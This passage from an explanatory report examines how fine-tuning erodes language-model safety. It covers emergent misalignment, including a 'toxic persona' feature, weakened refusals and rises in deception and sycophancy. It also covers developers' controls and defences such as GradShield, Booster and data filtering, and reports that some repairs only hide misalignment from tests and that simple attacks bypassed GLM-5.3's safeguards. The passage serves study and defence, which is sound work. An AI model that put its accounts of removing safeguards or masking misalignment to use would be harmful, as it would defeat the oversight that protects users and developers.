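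Few companies would train a model to sabotage code, but many might have flawed data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with incorrect advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, but not with correct advice on the same subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and are harder for a modifier to find. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. However, they generated the bad examples with a language model. Ordinary data written by people had a much weaker effect, causing broad misalignment only when the tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

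### The internal cause, and reversal

The same OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components called features, many of which people can interpret. Theirs had 2.1 million. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose increase looked most interesting, and tested those by artificially strengthening or weakening them.

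One feature had an especially strong effect. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the tuned models suppressed them. The researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more probable from a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. In STAMP's terms, the modifier meant to change one rule in the control algorithm but changed something on which many rules depend.

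Later work partly supports this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one study in which separately trained models converged on nearly the same internal direction, and another in which different narrow tasks changed the weights in overlapping ways. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for manipulation, role-play and sarcasm, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and responding to a crisis, but most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature and argues that some of the apparent misalignment may reflect quirks of the training data and the tests.

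Further training can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead, a different subject, reduced it to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels, and the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

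This reversal may be less secure than it looks. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* also showed almost immediate recovery at first, but the good and bad examples differed in length, and that difference accounted for most of the apparent speed. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back out repeatedly. If that holds more widely, a repair by one modifier offers little protection against the next modifier's data.

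### How common it is, and in which models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They compared a version of each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning on code in general. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the open-weight models, wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code and about tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

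GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed it in both of two training runs, and three others showed it in one. The effect tended to be more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67).

Misalignment also tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven runs with the effect, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. Their medical experiment limits that conclusion, because all 12 models they trained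 on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of what the models had learned about the task. The training taught some of this misalignment directly, since their test includes questions about harm and safety.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models of up to 70 billion weights on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, the score is

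$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where $r$ is the original model's rate of bad answers and $r'$ is the tuned model's. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the score is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. Zero means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model also dropped almost seven percentage points on general tests. The training method may explain Qwen3.8's near-zero score. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, the LoRA corrections left out part of the mechanism that combines information across tokens, so a fine-tune that reached those parts might have a different effect. Gemma-4-31B, the other recent model in the group, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception.

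Size did not predict susceptibility among these eight models. This does not necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because their correlation depends mostly on models with more than 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested none that large.

| Effect | Most recent or largest models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data weakens refusals | GPT-4.1 (Zhang and colleagues) | Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 12.4% |
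| Training away refusals of harmless requests weakens refusals of harmful ones | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B (*Safety Offset Learning*) | Harm scores of 2.82 and 2.08 out of 5 |
| Insecure code causes broad misalignment | DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Present in both training runs |
| Various narrow bad datasets cause broad misalignment | Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.8-27B (Domingues and colleagues) | Small on average, with a large rise in deception for Gemma; almost none for Qwen |

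There is little evidence on how fine-tuning with harmless data affects large models, and the refusal-to-compliance explanation has not been tested on models with more than eight billion parameters. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and none of these experiments used a leading closed model from 2026. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so outside researchers will have fewer ways to run experiments on such models.

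### Why the developer's test results stop applying

A safety test estimates how often one particular set of weights produces bad answers to a set of prompts. In the notation used for the control algorithm, the quantity is

$$R(\Phi) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} P_{\Phi}(\text{bad answer} \mid x)$$

where $T$ is the set of test prompts. Fine-tuning replaces $\Phi$ with $\Phi'$, so the modifier needs $R(\Phi')$. The developer's figure gives no bound on it, and neither does success on the new task, because the fine-tuning objective covers only the modifier's examples. The published result is still true of the original model, but the modifier no longer runs that model. Shell's staff at Moerdijk were in a similar position when they relied on tests of an older catalyst.

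Fraser and colleagues' experiments show why adjusting the developer's figure by a typical loss would be unreliable. They trained 150 versions of two small models and gave each one 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two versions of a Llama model complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40, although they differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Repeated tests of a single model also varied more for the tuned versions than for the originals. One tuned model scolded the user for a racist request in one test and fulfilled it in another. Test results for one derivative model may therefore not apply to the next, even if the clinic company reruns the same job on the same transcripts.

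Fine-tuning can also make safety measurements unreliable. One of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' datasets trains models to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. After training on it, Qwen3-8B's apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. But the Qwen models trained on this dataset had begun to answer safety questions with single letters too, and the automated judge often classified those letters as unsafe. Since a single letter gives no harmful help, much of the apparent increase reflected the model's lost ability to converse.

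Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the test. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics was clearly safer than the original on one public set of harmful requests and less safe on another. The judges also disagreed, partly because one looked for harmful content and the other for any failure to refuse. For the smallest Llama model, the harmful-content score often fell during training while the score for failure to refuse rose. A modifier therefore cannot compare its score with the developer's published one unless both used the same prompts, judge and settings.

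A single combined score hides changes in individual behaviours. Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code and tested them on Betley and colleagues' eight original questions. The models gave no misaligned answers on average, but their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

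### What a modifier would have to re-test

The clinic company's first step would be to run every test on both the original model and the tuned one, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Otherwise it cannot tell what its fine-tune changed. Its tests of chest-pain calls cover the task. To find changes elsewhere, it would also need:

- **Harmful requests, scored by category.** Qi and colleagues found uneven losses, so an acceptable average could hide a sharp fall in one category.
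- **Innocent questions that a misaligned model might answer badly.** These should cover deception, discrimination, false claims and sycophancy separately. The clinic should include callers in distress, given that bad training data can weaken the features for empathy and crisis response.
- **General ability and coherence.** Without these, the company might mistake confused answers for harmful ones, or overlook the confusion.
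- **Prompts in the format of the real calls.** A tuned model may respond to a written test question quite differently from the way it responds to a caller.

The company would have to ask each question several times, since a single good answer may be luck, and have people read some of the answers that the automated judge has scored. Detecting rare failures takes many trials. A model that fails on 1% of a certain kind of call still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 test calls of that kind. Saving and testing intermediate versions would also help, because the company could choose one that has learned the task but whose other behavior has not yet changed. It would have to repeat the tests after each retraining.

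Even then, some changes could escape detection. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it, so that models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Prompts that resemble the training data are a sensible place to look for such cues. Internal measurements might give an earlier warning. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the ordinary tests still found no misalignment. A modifier with the expertise could attempt this kind of measurement on an open-weight model, but a customer of a hosted service could not, because the developer holds the weights.

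## What a developer can enforce when it runs the fine-tuning

A developer that hosts fine-tuning receives the training data, runs the training and handles every request to the finished model. If the clinic company uploads its 5,000 transcripts to such a service, the developer can intervene at six steps.

### The control loop

| Step | Control action | Feedback to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and terms of use | Accept, restrict or refuse the customer | The customer's identity, stated purpose and record |
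| Data screening | Reject the file or remove examples | What a filter finds in the examples |
| Training | Set the method and its limits, or stop the job | Training metrics and intermediate versions |
| Test before release | Release or block the tuned model | Its answers to the developer's test prompts |
| Monitoring in use | Investigate, warn or filter | Requests, answers, repeated tests and complaints |
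| Withdrawal | Suspend the model or the customer | Whether the requests stop, and how the customer copes |

Vetting can stop a customer with a bad record or an unacceptable purpose. OpenAI typically relies on custom contracts to secure large partners' compliance with its terms, according to its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026). But the clinic company would pass any such check, because its business is legitimate and it doesn't know that ten of its transcripts conceal a transfer to a nurse.

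Microsoft lets customers fine-tune OpenAI models on its cloud service. It did not build these models, but it holds the tuned weights and so has the same points of control as a developer. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide written for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes a filter that checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. If the filter finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer is told which categories caused the failure and is not charged. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

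Screening can miss harmful data that looks harmless, and it can also reject useful data. Some of the clinic's callers may talk about harming themselves, and if a filter rejected the file for that reason, the company might delete those calls. The tuned model would then have no examples of how to handle such callers.

The developer decides which training settings a customer may choose. AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) gives a range of one to five epochs for Amazon's own Nova models. The customer has more influence in reinforcement fine-tuning because it writes the rule that scores the model's answers, so the developer has to review that rule as well as the prompts. A reward for short calls could train the clinic's model to hang up early, even if every prompt is an ordinary question from a caller. Training metrics give little warning of this because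 they measure success at the customer's task.

The test before release is run on the new weights, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the original model's results, which no longer apply. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including self-harm instructions, hate, illicit acts and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI blocks the tuned model if too many answers in any category fail to meet that category's pass threshold. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks them for the same four kinds of harm as its data filter.

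No category on either list covers deception in general, sycophancy or a failure to transfer a caller. The thresholds also allow some failures. Zhang and colleagues could query their tuned GPT-4.1 model, so OpenAI had not blocked it, despite its weakened refusals. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to check that a tuned model suits their purpose.

A safety test can also reject a safe model. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model fine-tuned on a dataset for planning data analysis had passed, but a new model trained with the same data, random seed and settings failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the fault was in the check rather than the data. Customers who often see such false alarms may start to dismiss real failures.

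The developer can keep testing a tuned model after release. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o fine-tuning, it promised continuous automated safety tests of tuned models and monitoring of their use (Peng, Allard and Heidel). Many tuned models serve the public through another company's application, so it is hard to tell which user broke the rules. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a partial remedy from November 11, 2026. An application can attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to its Gemini requests, so that Google can act against one person instead of cutting off the whole project.

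Monitoring works best for harm that is visible in the text. A call with a missed report of chest pain may look ordinary, so the developer learns of the mistake only if the clinic company shares it, whether under the contract or by habit.

The strongest action a developer can take is to withdraw access to a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. It can also cut off a customer. In August 2026 it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms. The dispute did not concern fine-tuning, but it shows how a contract can delay withdrawal. OpenAI gave the maximum notice in the contract and proposed a shutoff date 76 days later.

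Suddenly withdrawing a model can also be dangerous. If the developer suspended the clinic's model overnight and the company had no fallback, callers with chest pain would reach nobody. Before the company connects the model to its phones, it needs a way to send every call to a person.

### Defences in the training process

Researchers have proposed ways to make the middle steps of the loop more reliable. GradShield, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2026, selects data by estimating what each example would do to the model's refusals, instead of judging what the example says. The developer first trains on all the data and tests the result. If the tuned model passes, the procedure ends there. If it fails, the developer gives each example a score, which in simplified form is

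$$h(x) = \nabla_{\Phi} L(x) \cdot \nabla_{\Phi} S$$

Here $L(x)$ measures how poorly the model fits example $x$, and $S$ measures how much more likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful test prompt with "I", as in "I can't help", than with "Sure". The gradient $\nabla_{\Phi}$ gives the direction in the space of weights that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient of $L$, so a small step of size $\eta$ changes $S$ by about $-\eta\,h(x)$. If $h(x)$ is 3 and the step size is 0.01, one step of training on $x$ lowers $S$ by about 0.03 and makes the model more likely to comply.

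The developer removes the examples that score above a cutoff, retrains from the original weights and repeats the test. It chooses the first cutoff from the spread of the scores, then lowers it if the new model is still unsafe or raises it if the model has become too weak at its task. If no cutoff produces a model that is both safe and good enough at its task within a fixed number of rounds, the developer rejects the job.

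Hu and colleagues compared this method with others on a Llama model with eight billion weights. They trained the model to summarise conversations, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones.

| Defence | Harmful compliance, openly harmful examples | Harmful compliance, less obvious examples | Task score, openly harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% | 0.53 |
| OpenAI's content filter | 75% | 29% | 0.54 |
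| Llama Guard, another content filter | 7% | 53% | 0.52 |
| Mixing in examples of safe answers | 93% | 8% | 0.52 |
| Safe LoRA, a repair after training | 99% | 62% | 0.52 |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% | 0.53 |

The original model scored 0.34 on the task, so GradShield kept all the improvement from fine-tuning. On four other tasks with openly harmful examples mixed in, it kept the model's compliance with harmful requests to 5% or less. Task scores fell by one to three points out of 100 on three of them and rose by four points on the fourth, school mathematics. GradShield was less effective when most of the data was harmful. With 90% harmful examples, the model still complied with 25% of harmful requests after two rounds of filtering.

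Scoring the examples takes about as much computing as one epoch, or a quarter of a four-epoch job, and the developer must also pay for the second training run. Jobs that pass the first test need neither. But this means the developer scores the examples only when a model fails that test, which Hu and colleagues assume is accurate. A clinic model that refused every harmful request but missed chest-pain reports would pass, and the developer would never examine the transcripts. The experiments covered only models with three to eight billion weights.

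Another approach limits how far training can move the weights, by adding a penalty to the ordinary objective:

$$\max_{\Phi'} \; \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \log P_{\Phi'}(y \mid x) \; - \; \lambda \,\lVert \Phi' - \Phi \rVert^2$$

The last term grows with the distance between the tuned weights $\Phi'$ and the original weights $\Phi$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and when it is very high, the model learns almost nothing. The penalty depends on how far the weights move but not in which direction, so if refusals depend on a small fraction of the weights, a short move can still remove them.

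The limits that commercial services already impose have the same weakness. Microsoft fine-tunes with LoRA, which trains few parameters, and Amazon caps the number of epochs. Hu and colleagues' undefended model was also trained with LoRA, at rank 8 and for only three epochs, yet it complied with 98% of harmful requests. A lower learning rate has helped against emergent misalignment, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment on GPT-4o, but nobody has shown that one setting is safe for every customer's data.

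A developer can also prepare the original model so that harmful training makes slow progress. In a method named Booster, the developer works out which change to the weights would make the model better at harmful answers, takes a small trial step that way, and measures the gradient again. A large difference between the two gradients means that a harmful fine-tune would advance quickly from this starting point. The developer restores the weights and then updates them with

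$$g = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient from ordinary safety training, and $g_h$ and $\tilde{g}_h$ are the harmful gradients before and after the trial step. The developer does this once, before any customer arrives, and never needs to see the customer's data.

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) tested Booster on a seven-billion-weight Llama model, both alone and combined with Vaccine, which trains a model to stay safe when its internal activity shifts. After harmful fine-tuning, the model with Booster alone refused most often, at 50%. The combination produced the least harmful text according to OpenAI's content filter, but each step of its safety training took about four times as much computing as usual. These results are too little evidence for a developer to rely on, because they come from ten prompts and one run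 of each version. The 50% rate represents five refusals, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Finally, the developer can repair a tuned model before releasing it. Safe LoRA keeps only the part of the finished correction $BA$ that lies in directions associated with safety training. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, it preserved the task score but restored little or no safety. They were testing Safe LoRA as a competitor to their own method, so better settings might have improved its result. A short round of training on refusals worked much better for Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4.1 model, and a developer could add such a round to every fine-tuning job.

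However, the provider has to repair the model after each fine-tune. Akram and colleagues point out that a provider may not know which examples caused the damage, how they altered the model, or whether someone will tune it again. OpenAI's service accepts an already tuned model as the starting point for another job. Restoring refusals does not undo other changes, including a tendency to end calls early.

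*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences applied before, during and after training against attacks made at other stages. Single-stage defences rarely worked against attacks from another stage, and their success depended on the model's design and prior safety training. A developer therefore has good reason to combine methods and test the combination on its own models.

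### How close a tunable closed model comes to an open one

Fine-tuning can undo safeguards whether it runs on the developer's servers or on a modifier's computer, so keeping the weights private may not achieve much. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by Qi and colleagues, argues that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is "much closer" in risk to an open one. It advises policymakers to focus on downstream use, information sharing and risk mitigation rather than on whether a model is open or closed.

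The brief relies on the same group's 2023 experiments, which support one part of the claim well. Removing the safeguards through OpenAI's service was as cheap and easy as removing them from downloaded weights. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards more than Llama's.

Later results are less uniform. OpenAI's service seems to have protected GPT-4o-mini in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, but Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning still did some damage to GPT-4.1. The brief is still correct that no mitigation guarantees safety, but a developer's checks can now make harmful fine-tuning less likely to succeed.

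The risk also depends on what happens after a bad fine-tune. A developer that hosts the tuned model can still:

- refuse or suspend a customer
- decide which models customers may tune, and by which methods
- inspect the training data and remove examples
- test the exact weights in use, and test them again after a complaint
- place filters around the model that the customer cannot delete
- examine records of use, as far as its privacy terms allow
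- repair or withdraw the tuned model everywhere at once
- stop anyone from copying the weights or building on them outside its service

A developer that has released its weights can do none of these things to a copy on someone else's computer. Suppose a tuned model mishandles one call a day. If the developer finds the fault and suspends the model after 30 days, the model will have mishandled about 30 calls. A copy that the developer can't suspend might run for three years and mishandle about 1,100.

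The comparison assumes that the developer learns of the fault. If the clinic company reports nothing, the hosted model could also run for three years. The brief's claim is therefore strongest for accidental, task-specific faults, where neither kind of developer knows the constraint or sees the outcome. When a customer deliberately removes safeguards, a developer that hosts the model and monitors its use has an advantage, because such misuse often appears in the requests and the developer can cut off the customer. The brief's advice to oversee downstream use makes sense in both cases, but it doesn't mean policymakers can ignore who holds the weights.

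### OpenAI's withdrawal and the services that remain

A developer can also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing in stages. It barred new customers from its self-serve service on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each on January 14, 2027, along with their tuned versions. A GPT-4.1 model that a customer tunes in early January will run for less than two weeks unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity. Reinforcement fine-tuning ended sooner in practice, because OpenAI supported it only for o4-mini, which it scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

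OpenAI's stated reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning are usefulness and cost. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told customers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. The company added that prompt-based approaches are "now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who thinks that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with the alternatives.

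OpenAI's *Model optimization* still lists several advantages of fine-tuning, such as learning from more examples than would fit in a single request and training a small, cheap model to do one job well. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI, said in Sawers's article that a few specialised companies are training models more than ever, while most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

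Other providers continue to offer hosted fine-tuning:

| Provider | Models that customers can tune | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Supervised tuning generally available since November 20, 2026 |
| Amazon | Several Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, as of July 2026 | Supervised and reinforcement tuning, and distillation, for Nova |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Training until the base model retires, then one more year of use |

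Google is still expanding its tuning service. In September 2026, Google Cloud added a preview of reinforcement tuning to its web console, where customers can write the reward as Python code or have another model score the answers. But restricting which models customers can tune also limits risk. Google opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to general tuning ten days after releasing the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and AWS offers tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. The Stanford comparison matters less for a developer's most capable models if customers cannot tune them.

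When OpenAI withdraws its models, some tuned copies can stay in service under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft plans to run customers' tuned GPT-4o models until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts down its own. Because the two companies have different rules for derivatives of the same model, whether a clinic company's model is still in service could depend on where the company trained it.

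The withdrawal also forces a change on customers. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, and a clinic company that switches to it will have to repeat its tests of chest-pain calls. OpenAI will still handle every request if the company moves its instructions into a system prompt, but will no longer be involved if the company instead trains an open-weight model on its own computers.

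## What a developer can enforce after releasing the weights

Suppose the clinic company leaves OpenAI's service, downloads an open-weight model and uses its own computers to train it on the same 5,000 transcripts. The model's developer does not receive the transcripts, run the training or handle the calls, and may never learn that the company uses its model.

### Which conditions for control remain

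The developer can still meet the first of Ashby's four conditions for control after release by keeping its goal, for example that the AI should not help anyone break into computers. But it can no longer observe or affect other people's copies, and its model of how those copies behave becomes less accurate as people retrain them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, considers this loss permanent. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people can remove a released model's safeguards, share copies of it and run it on private systems that nobody else can monitor.

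A developer that releases a model's weights still controls its own hosted service. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, launched its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 and released the weights later that month. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists its protections: systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Whoever runs the model does the screening and monitoring, so a person who downloads GLM-5.3 can leave them out. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

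The developer still gets some feedback from published research, news reports, complaints and download counts. The Hugging Face page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. The clinic company's copy would be one download among hundreds of thousands, and its tuned model would not appear on that page unless the company published it.

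The developer can publish a corrected model but can't make people who hold the old one switch to it. It can also ask a model hub to take down a harmful derivative, but this doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. The developer therefore has to do most of its work before or at release.

### Testing the worst case first

A developer can act as a hostile modifier to estimate what one might achieve. OpenAI did this before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

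The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the tuned versions with other open and closed models.

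The tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but it did not increase it substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

For a release decision, Wallace and colleagues needed to estimate something other than the original model's safety score:

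$$H_{\max} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(a(\Phi))$$

Here $a$ is one way of altering the weights $\Phi$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all alterations that modifiers could have the resources to make, and $H$ measures how much the altered model could contribute to a particular harm. Because nobody can try everything in $\mathcal{A}$, testing gives a lower bound on $H_{\max}$, which a modifier with a better method could exceed.

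Z.ai's models show how much further training can add. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model and attributes every improvement to training after that base stage. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Z.ai had rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them.

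A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 that used only small fine-tunes would probably not have revealed this potential. Few third parties that modify a model have Z.ai's resources, but a developer has to decide what level of resources to plan for.

Judging a release by how much it adds to existing open-weight models can also miss gradual increases. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the best earlier one, no single release changes much, but together they add 30 points. The method also covers only the harms a developer thinks to test, and developers are unlikely to test for missed reports of chest pain.

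### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a training set, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of terms to pick out documents for closer inspection, then used a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to select which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing.

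The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what defences added after pretraining had withstood. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

Those limits are the defence's tampering budget, the most retraining that researchers have shown it to withstand. The budget is large for a fine-tune but small compared with the original training, which used about 550 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times the budget. A well-funded modifier could exceed it.

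Filtering also fails if somebody supplies the missing information later. The filtered models could still use dangerous text when it appeared in their prompt, for example through a search tool, so a modifier could add retrieval without changing the weights. Filtering is probably better at removing a separate body of facts than a general skill. Much of what a model needs to know to attack software is also useful for writing and repairing it, so a developer that removed it all might produce a poor coding model.

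A developer can combine filtering with worst-case testing, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning without training a model from scratch. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights to make the safeguard withstand them. They reported that it held for hundreds of fine-tuning steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and one other, and found that modest changes to the attack, such as a new random seed or a different order of training examples, could defeat defences that had looked durable.

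Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack succeeds in only 5% of runs, someone who runs it 50 times with different seeds has about a 92% chance of at least one success. They can then publish the altered model, so nobody else has to repeat the work. A developer that hosts fine-tuning might notice 50 suspicious jobs, but it cannot see training runs on private computers.

What developers can enforce after release has not changed much since 2024. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a news summary, mentions a recent preprint that found no current approach withstands every tampering attack. AISI likewise writes that nothing guarantees safety, but thinks several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination. A partial defence may still stop someone who would give up after one failed attempt.

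### Holding the weights back

A developer can also delay releasing the weights, since it cannot undo the release. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, Z.ai published the weights on August 25, so the delay lasted 11 days.

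During such a delay, testing might reveal a danger serious enough to cancel the release, which is possible only before the weights are released. Z.ai could also strengthen the model's refusals, although people who modify the model can remove them afterwards. The most lasting benefit comes from fixing security flaws in other people's software. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 such flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for more. Once a project has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the update, an attacker with GLM-5.3 cannot use that flaw against them.

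Z.ai's eleven-day delay gave defenders little extra time to prepare. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, a gap it regards as time for defenders to prepare. If the gap is four months, the delay lengthened it by about 9%.

Many experts favour a staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has kept its strongest cybersecurity model, Mythos 5, at an early stage of release. It offers the model only to vetted organisations, according to Baptista and Chen's news report on the launch of GLM-5.3.

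A staged release gives a developer time to learn, but what it learns depends on what each stage lets people do with the model. Z.ai would learn little about what modifiers might do with the weights by watching people use a hosted model. To find out, it would have to let some trusted partners fine-tune the model before releasing the weights.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its weights were released. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders can also benefit from them.

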